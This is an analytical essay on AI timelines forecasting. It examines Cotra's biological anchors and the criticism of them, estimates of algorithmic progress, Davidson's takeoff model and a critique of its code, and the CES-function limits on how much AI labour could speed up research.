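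The list of anchors could also be incomplete. Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for compute requirements higher than the anchors suggest, but made no similar allowance for lower ones. A method that needs far less compute than any anchor, perhaps one not based on brains or present-day machine learning, is covered only by the lower tails of the six distributions.

### Evolution and the worms

The evolution anchor is the easiest to check, because it comes from one multiplication:

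total FLOP = time since the first neurons × computation in all nervous systems at any moment

Cotra set the time at 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. She based the computation per second on nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10²⁰ and 10²² at any moment. There were no humans for most of evolutionary history, but there were presumably plenty of very small animals, so she used the worms to represent everything that came before us. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she credited each worm with 10⁴ FLOP per second. With 10²¹ worms, that comes to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than the total for all human brains alive today. Multiplying by the time gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

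The most conservative estimate of the compute needed to build something as intelligent as a person depends mostly on the number of worms. That number alone is uncertain by two orders of magnitude, and other errors could go either way. Wild populations are bigger than an efficient search for intelligence would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability, so engineers could probably manage with less compute. But the calculation also ignores any computation in the cells that preceded neurons, which would raise the estimate. Cotra believed there were fairly simple ways to improve on evolution, but she left the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP, a choice she called "an easy fudge". She did so partly because lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed odd for a hypothesis about a less efficient kind of search.

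Nuño Sempere points out a larger omission in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. The calculation counts only animals' neurons and leaves out the world they evolved in. Simulating that world could take many orders of magnitude more compute, in which case 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be a ceiling. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt set out to quantify this problem but made little progress. They instead calculated how much computation the total solar energy received by the Earth could have powered. They got 6×10⁴⁰ FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2×10⁴⁰ at that of the whole human body. They regard both as upper limits, since most living things turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do.

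That is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, given that one method starts from the number of worms and the other from the amount of sunlight. The two results are not independent, because both methods rely on an estimate of how many FLOP a nervous system performs and both leave out the compute needed to simulate the environment.

The choice between these figures hardly affects the forecast. Moving the median from 10⁴¹ to 2×10⁴⁰ shifts a distribution several orders of magnitude wide by 0.7 orders of magnitude, and the anchor has only 10% of the weight, so the probability for any given year changes by less than one percentage point. Cotra bases her confidence that evolution's compute would be enough on a simpler comparison with AlphaStar. By this count, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution, which would suggest a program about as capable as the earliest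 jellyfish-like animals, yet it played StarCraft at a professional level.

### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs, whatever the estimate. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations first with Moravec and later with Open Philanthropy, argues that a brain and an AI program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec could have been right about the brain's speed and still have had no way of knowing what a program on a machine that fast could do. On this view, Cotra's extra quantities (the number of parameters, the amount of data, the horizon) don't help, because the first real AGI might have a design to which they don't apply.

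If Yudkowsky is right, combining the anchors doesn't help either, because a weighted average of six numbers unrelated to the requirement is also unrelated to it, however carefully someone chooses the weights. Yudkowsky also suspected that a model with this many adjustable inputs had reproduced the date that people find comfortable. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, which fits Platt's law, an old joke that people always predict strong AI about 30 years ahead.

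Karnofsky replied that much of this criticism is aimed at an assumption the report does not make. Cotra's argument requires only that brute-force training of a brain-sized network would work, even if the first transformative AI is built another way. By the time a developer can afford that method, someone will probably have used it or a cheaper one, possibly one nobody has thought of yet. He was less impressed by Platt's law, since his own median was 40 years away and other readers of the report whom he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

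In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and says developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the model pictures. He uses the anchors to decide which probabilities are reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
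| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

On Cotra's projections, developers could afford what he calls "absurdly big training runs" by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve any other problems. He says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. For most topics he would take that to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a strong claim carried a burden of proof.

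On this reading, an estimate can be wrong by several OOMs and still be useful as a bound, and the argument doesn't require engineers to imitate worms. But the ranges are so wide that they rule out very little, and they depend as much on Karnofsky's sense of what is surprising as on any calculation. He has also said that someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology should not change their mind because of the report. It is also not obvious that the model gives a bound, since the obstacles it leaves out could make the true date later. Cotra herself settled on treating its output as a rough central estimate.

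Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of a soft upper bound. He replied that the compute-heavy method gives a bound only if it works at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Large language models have since improved far beyond the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stop. Developers also changed their training methods, so this is not a clean test of scale alone, but Karnofsky's view on this point looks much better than Yudkowsky's. Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that events have mostly favoured the report where contemporaries challenged its assumptions. That supports the premise that compute drives progress, but it does not show that any of the six medians was close to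 the right number.

People disagree about how far a weak argument should move anyone when there is nothing better. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that natural and artificial designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other and that compute drives progress fairly reliably, so he wrote, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". The defender in the 2025 discussion said something similar, calling this the worst way of forecasting timelines apart from all the others. Another participant objected that the clearest available model can still be very unlikely to be true, in which case working it out in detail should barely change anyone's overall view. The defender replied that the framework had a medium chance of being a good one, even if many details were wrong. That seems about right for the framework,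 but the case for any particular anchor is weaker.

### Kokotajlo's spreadsheet

In the same discussion, a critic questioned Kokotajlo's median of about 2030, which he got by putting his own parameter values into Cotra's spreadsheet. The critic argued that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, it would be more honest to admit that forecasters start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match. Kokotajlo did not think he had done this. He remembered that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure, and he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

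The critic's reading has some merit. Kokotajlo had earlier explained that when he used the model, he replaced the six anchors with his own distribution for the training requirement, based partly on them. He disagreed with Cotra largely because he thought her distribution put the requirement too high. He therefore used his own judgement for the input that most needed evidence. Cotra did something similar in 2022, when she moved her median by ten years without rerunning the spreadsheet. Other people have used the model just as freely. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes as few parameters as possible and still arrives at earlier dates.

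A forecaster with no opinion about dates could have reached a median near 2030, close to Kokotajlo's, by keeping Cotra's anchors and raising only her growth rates. If effective compute starts at GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows tenfold a year, which is close to the measured trend, it passes 3×10³⁴ FLOP in about 2031. That figure is Cotra's medium-horizon median and is near the middle of her combined distribution.

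The exchange can't settle whether Kokotajlo's parameters or his date came first, because he was describing from memory something he had done years earlier. A fair test would need a record of the parameters he chose before he saw the date. The order matters less for inputs that can be checked. Anyone can compare an assumed rate of spending growth with what companies went on to spend, whatever the forecaster's reason for choosing it. But nobody can check an assumed training requirement this way until someone builds the AI in question, so the critic's suspicion about that input is hard to answer.

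Another participant defended the model's structure by comparing it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as how often life arises. Few people think the equation is wrong, but Drake's original inputs implied anything from a thousand civilisations to a hundred million. The comparison therefore also shows that a correct formula is not very informative when its inputs are this uncertain.

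### Do the extreme anchors cancel out?

The lifetime anchor looks too low and the evolution anchor too high, but these errors don't necessarily balance. The midpoint between the two medians, on a logarithmic scale, is 3×10³⁴ FLOP, which happens to be exactly the median of the medium-horizon anchor, the one Cotra considered most likely.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra had raised the lifetime anchor by four orders of magnitude, three for the inefficiency of human designs and one for evidence from the market, but left the evolution anchor unchanged. Without that adjustment, the anchors would be 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, and their midpoint would be a hundred times lower. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that would move the date about five years earlier.

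The anchors' errors mostly aren't independent, so they can't be expected to cancel. All six anchors use the same conversion from synaptic firings to FLOP. If each firing were equivalent to a hundred times as much computation, every median would rise by at least two orders of magnitude. The three horizon anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, also share their assumptions about parameters and data.

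Including the extremes has the benefit of keeping the distribution wide, which fairly reflects how little anyone knew in 2020. Cotra had noticed that people tended to expect human-level AI either any day now or in about 70 years, and she wanted to show how the requirement could fall in between. The median barely moved when she made the weights equal, because she was adding weight at both ends. The two ends don't balance in the same way when estimating the chance of transformative AI within ten years. Only the low end of the distribution is affordable that soon, so the evolution anchor can't offset an error in the lifetime anchor.

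## How do the models count better algorithms as extra compute?

To calculate effective compute, forecasters need to know how much physical compute a better algorithm replaces. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the FLOP the old method needed, it has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

In the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho illustrates this with a line on a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm moves the line to the left by the same distance at every point. Cotra assumed that the gain doubles every two to three and a half years. Most later estimates for the largest models are faster, though by differing amounts. Recent experiments suggest that the line may also get steeper.

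### Fixing a target and counting operations

The first widely used measurement came from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained a series of newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved every 16 months, the rate Cotra used as her main evidence.

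Small choices affect this figure. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how learning speed varied when training the newer networks, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

They then multiplied the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, a calculation that timelines models rely on. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this step more speculative than the rest of their work. It assumes that a single scale can measure capability, that efficiency gains on one task carry over to others, and that those gains are the same size in small and large training runs.

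Their own results suggest that the rate varies between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. All the tasks they measured had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress, and they did not know whether other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning, would show similar gains. They still thought their method underestimated progress, because it leaves out the ideas that first make an ability possible. For example, nobody tried to match AlexNet by scaling up earlier systems, which might have taken an enormous amount of compute.

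### Later estimates for vision and language

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten. Algorithms look unimportant if old networks can reach the target with a little more compute, but seem to explain nearly everything if the target is so hard that old networks might never reach it.

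Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a single equation to the accuracy, compute, data and publication date of many image classifiers. The equation includes a term for the calendar year, which picks up any improvement that compute and data do not explain. The fit gave the nine-month halving time mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did much the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each predicted standard texts. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of training data count for more, at a constant exponential rate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI rounds this to threefold, the figure that many forecasts use. The paper's estimates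 implied a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but the team did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data.

Two estimates from 2025 use broader measures of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single scale of capability can go. They gave each of 179 models a capability score and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, choosing the numbers so that the difference between the two predicts how well the model does:

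score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and its slope depends on the benchmark. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, but for benchmarks with more than 40 results it explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors follow a pattern, with several Anthropic models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons instead. Its estimate includes some of the training that follows pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), but its figure for how much extra compute lengthens the horizon is based on only two model families.

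| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition at any accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |

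The last two ranges come from Epoch AI, which also gives a much wider range of 1.5× to 64× for the 2024 language study after updating its data. Even these ranges may be too narrow. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, but some clearly have better ones. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho, who worked on both language studies, calls this objection potentially devastating.

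Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Forecasts vary widely across that interval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If the requirement is nine OOMs away, combining that growth with Ho's estimates gives a wait of nine years at the bottom of the interval and less than four at the top. Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the bottom of Ho's interval.

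### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

A tenfold efficiency gain every year would be hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be a million times more efficient, yet both are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested innovations one at a time to find the source of the gains. They took a small modern transformer, swapped components for older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations had each saved less than half the compute. Combining all the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers from the LSTM (the leading earlier design for language), gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying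 the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total for small models stayed under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated this trend to about 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, where the switch to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better balance between network size and data gives another 3.7-fold gain and also matters more in large runs. Everything else they counted gives only 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for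 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress might have given only a 20-fold gain.

The LSTM experiments stopped below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the main result extrapolates them by five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and have put far less work into scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The older data don't show whether the effect of scale changes over time. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tried equations that let it change, and these fitted about as well as their preferred equation, which kept it constant.

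Size also can't explain everything, since models have improved while training compute barely grew. Better data is a likely reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

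Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to matter less in large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think the main benefit of better training recipes was to stop very large training runs from breaking down. That benefit is hard to express as a saving in FLOP, because the older method might not work at that size. If they are right, some gains shrink with scale while others grow, so the rate of algorithmic progress measured at one size is a poor guide to the rate at another.

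### Counting the same growth twice

When a new algorithm makes better use of extra compute than an old one, the gain between them depends on how much compute the developer uses. In the simplest case:

gain = k × Cˢ

C is training compute, k is a constant, and s determines how quickly the advantage grows with compute. If s is zero, the gain is the same at every size, as the forecasting models assume. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, then even without new inventions the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, which makes s about 0.35. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series of modern transformers shows a constant twofold gain, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is zero.

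A timelines model that treats the 63% as the yearly product of research will go wrong when growth in compute slows:

| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute if algorithms improve with time | Growth if the gain comes only from scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 0.82 OOMs a year | 0.82 OOMs a year |
| Twofold a year | 0.51 OOMs a year | 0.41 OOMs a year |
| None | 0.21 OOMs a year | 0 |

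The two explanations give the same forecast while compute keeps growing at its old pace, so past data from such a period can't distinguish them. Their forecasts diverge once budgets level off, which most models assume will eventually happen. Limits on chips or energy would then slow algorithmic progress too.

A forecaster can also count the transformer twice. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, which already included the transformer. If the growth rate also includes the transformer's rising advantage over an LSTM, the same improvement both lowers the starting requirement and speeds up progress towards it. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year and no other algorithmic progress, developers would take about 15 years to close a gap of nine OOMs. Adding the 63% wrongly cuts this to 11. To avoid this error, the forecaster must use the same base year for both numbers and also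 measure the gain against the algorithm that the requirement assumes.

### Reinforcement learning, answering time and data

Most of these estimates describe pre-training, but much of the recent progress has come from what follows it, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Companies publish little about how much compute this takes, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly its efficiency improves. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about ten times more efficient on science and mathematics benchmarks. This estimate covers a single jump, so it does not show how often such jumps will come.

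Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Two systems with identical training can therefore perform differently depending on how long they run, and training compute does not measure that difference. If a forecaster treats the tenfold gain as a saving in training, the forecasting model includes the gain but omits the extra compute used for every answer. Developers also make the opposite trade. According to Patel and Han, they train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla balance recommends, because a smaller network with more training takes less compute to run. Some training FLOP therefore goes towards reducing the compute per answer instead of increasing ability.

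So far, the efficiency of running models seems to have improved about as fast as the efficiency of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate based on the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. In that estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware, close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain in pre-training efficiency. Hernandez and Brown had found similar rates of improvement for training and running image classifiers. These findings make it more reasonable to use one rate for both, though the price estimate covers few models and has a 90% range from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

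Data is a separate input that most timelines models do not represent. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the group's model implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. Past gains from better data may be hard to repeat, because most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering it again can bring only limited gains. Developers can also have one model generate training material for another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The method also depends on a stronger model already existing, so the result doesn't show that developers could build an even stronger one with a similar saving in compute.

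It is less clear how much a shortage of data would delay advanced AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow a period of very rapid progress but not prevent it. Even if that is right, a model that leaves data out will tend to predict dates that are too early.

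### Why modellers still use one number

The AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows Epoch AI's capability index by default, which combines benchmarks using the same method as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The model still uses effective compute, and each additional order of magnitude adds a fixed number of points to the index. The group points out that effective compute always depended on some measure of capability, since working out how much compute an algorithm saves requires first deciding what counts as equal performance.

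Forecasters have good reasons to keep the approximation. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the capability of the best models without using information about dates or compute, and found that it rose in a nearly straight line over time. Researchers disagree about how much of this steady growth to credit to algorithms, but a short-range forecast depends more on the total than on how it divides among its causes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still multiplies better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms into a single growth rate of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative.

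This defence works best for the next few years, while spending is still rising quickly. A forecast for the late 2030s depends on how fast algorithms improve after spending growth slows, and that can't be predicted from the historical rate alone. Until someone repeats the scaling experiments with much larger models, forecasters should run the forecasting model twice, once with algorithmic progress continuing at its historical rate and once with it slowing as compute growth slows.

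## How easily can AI labour replace human researchers and compute in the models?

Cotra's model leaves out the help that developers get from earlier AI systems. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy adds it, so its forecast depends on how well AI can replace people and on how much extra labour helps without extra compute for experiments.

### Davidson's model

Davidson measured AI by the share of the economy's cognitive tasks it can do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He counted AI as able to "readily" do a task if firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. He defined AGI as AI that can readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He mainly wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them, a period he called takeoff.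 Automating 20% of tasks would be enough to add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

Davidson's model starts from two compute requirements. His median estimate for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he assumed that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. The ratio of the two is called the "effective FLOP gap".

He had only weak evidence for a gap of four OOMs. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five OOMs in total. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggested about two. Firms also find it hard to hand over 20% of a job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can usefully do that much may have to be almost as capable as AI that can do all of it. He thought anything from one to eight OOMs was plausible.

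From there, the model advances in short time steps. At each step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then adds to human work on algorithms and chips, so algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar rise faster. AI also makes the economy bigger, which raises spending on training.

Davidson used historical data to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, each doubling of spending has produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though he called the spending data behind this figure shaky.

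The model also assumes that investment speeds up once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, because investors "wake up" to its value. From then on, human labour in software research grows by 25% a year instead of about 20%, and investment in hardware research by 17% instead of about 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

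| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the research | 5 |
| Median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs | 3 |

AI's contribution to research and growth shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The median in the last row is lower still, partly because research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff length varies widely across the random runs, from less than 10 months in the shortest tenth to more than 12 years in the longest tenth.

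Davidson's model gave a median year of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than the median he gave for Cotra's model, although both used the same distribution for the training requirement. He attributed about six of those ten years to AI's help before AGI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that by the time AI could automate 20% of tasks in the general economy, it would have automated 20–40% of AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

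### An assumption in the code

Davidson chose the FLOP requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, and the model's code calculates the rest. A critic who read the code found that it divides the 100% requirement by the 20% requirement and takes the seventh root. If T is the requirement for all tasks and u is that seventh root, AI needs T/u⁴ FLOP for half the tasks, T/u⁷ for 20%, T/u⁸·⁵ for 10% and T/u⁹·⁵ for 5%.

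Suppose a forecaster thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, perhaps because AI can learn them only through very long reinforcement learning, but agrees with him about the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. The forecaster would raise T from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, which keeps the 20% requirement at 10³². But these changes also raise u from 3.7 to 10, which makes every task below the 20% mark easier to automate.

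| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess (FLOP) | Hardest tasks made harder, Davidson's code | Same change, critic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5×10³³ | 10³⁵ | 5×10³⁶ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4×10³¹ | 3×10³⁰ | 1.4×10³¹ |
| 5% | 4×10³⁰ | 3×10²⁹ | 4×10³⁰ |

The requirement for automating 6% of tasks, the point at which investors take notice, falls about tenfold. When the critic ran the model with these inputs, that point arrived about 2.5 years sooner, even though the forecaster had only become more pessimistic about other tasks.

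The critic's alternative sets each requirement below 20% to a constant fraction of the 20% requirement, and the 50% requirement to a weighted average of the 20% and 100% requirements. With Davidson's original inputs, it gives the same thresholds as his code. With the harder tasks, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6, and the early thresholds don't change.

The two versions also give different results if some trick allows AI that can do 20% of tasks to do all of them with almost no extra compute. In Davidson's version, this delays the wake-up by three years and brings AGI forward by just over a year. In the critic's version, the wake-up date doesn't change and AGI comes 3.4 years sooner.

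In comments on the critique before its publication, Davidson argued for linking the two ranges because, if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below 20% probably are too. This is reasonable for someone who is unsure how much tasks vary in general, but not for someone whose new information is only about the hardest tasks.

The formula also doesn't match Davidson's opinion. It puts two OOMs between the first tasks and the 20% mark and four between 20% and 100%, but he wrote that the lower range was probably at least about as wide as the upper one. When the critic adjusted the thresholds to fit this view, the model's forecast for AGI moved a little over two years earlier.

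### Epoch AI's GATE model

Davidson chose the growth rates of investment himself, along with the 6% threshold that triggers them. Two years later, Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of automation and a model of the whole economy. Investment in GATE is "endogenous", meaning that it follows from other quantities in the model, such as growth and automation, rather than from a schedule the forecaster sets in advance. The model also includes adjustment costs, the expense of changing investment quickly.

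This makes GATE better suited to studying how fast money would flow into AI if automation were very profitable. Davidson built his model to estimate how many years takeoff would last, while Epoch AI built GATE to simulate the effects of automation on the economy. GATE's online version lets users try out policies as well as parameters.

Both models use semi-endogenous growth, in which progress comes from research but new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research. AI can supply much more labour for that research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers still need compute to test their ideas, and adjustment costs are one reason the supply of chips can't increase suddenly.

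### The limit on research when compute is fixed

Economists often represent two inputs that partly replace each other with a CES function, which has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). We measure both inputs so that they start at 1, which makes output start at 1 too.

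If compute is held at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as AI increases labour, L. At ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L. As labour grows without limit, this term approaches zero and output approaches a maximum of α^(1/ρ). The table uses α = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
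| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 87 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The AI Futures Model's median ρ for labour and compute is −0.155. With unlimited coding labour, research could speed up by a factor of at most 87 at that value. A seemingly small change to −0.5 lowers this limit to 4, and makes it less likely that automated research accelerates sharply. Few readers of a headline date will know that the model contains this parameter. The AI Futures Project is very unsure about the limit, and its 90% range of 2 to 201 corresponds to ρ between −1 and about −0.13 at α = 0.5.

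The differences are also hard to see in advance. Ten times as much labour raises output by a factor of 2.3 at ρ = −0.5 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, even though output at ρ = −0.5 is already more than halfway to its limit and output at ρ = 0 has no limit. At ρ = −0.155, even a million times as much labour raises output only about halfway to its limit of 87 times the starting level.

The weight α also matters. At ρ = −0.5, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit from 4 to 100. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs without any extra machinery would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but increase world output only sixfold.

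A similar calculation covers the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI automates a share x of tasks, Davidson's model gives a speed-up between these two values:

minimum = 1/(1−x)

maximum = 1/(1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

If AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half. Each remaining task then gets twice as many people, so output at least doubles. Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would multiply output by a further 4 under Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, for a maximum of eight times the original level. The AI Futures Model uses ρ = −2 for substitution between coding tasks, which would lower the maximum to 2.8 times.

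Davidson's model leaves out new tasks that the economy may create and that AI can't do. He also suggested lowering ρ to allow for them. His critic objected that ρ would then mean something different, and that nobody has shown the rest of the model still works under the new meaning. The training requirement would also have to cover tasks that don't exist yet, so the forecaster would have to predict them before running the model.

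The same critic used ρ to challenge one of Davidson's main conclusions. Davidson had argued that if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because weaker AI systems become useful earlier and start helping with research. This holds only if the other parameters also stay the same, and whatever makes takeoff slow could also make AI labour a poorer substitute for human labour. When the critic widened the gap to 10⁷, lowered ρ in research to −1.25 and removed the option of making up for less training with more compute at run time, a slower takeoff went with a later AGI.

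### What AI companies' spending suggests

Davidson considered only weakly relevant evidence when he chose −0.5. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from data on AI companies. They begin with the condition for an explosion, by which they mean that algorithms improve ever faster while the amount of compute stays the same:

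improvement in algorithms per unit of time = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the current quality of algorithms, F is research effort from the CES function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ sets whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

If ρ is above 0, an explosion occurs when φ + λ > 1. If ρ is 0, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so the condition becomes φ + (1−α)λ > 1. If ρ is below 0, research effort has a limit, so φ alone must be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion without AI.

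This condition is stricter than a timelines forecaster needs. A model with ρ = −0.155 fails it, but enough labour could still make research dozens of times faster before it neared the limit.

To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over this period while compute got much cheaper. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee:

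ln(compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

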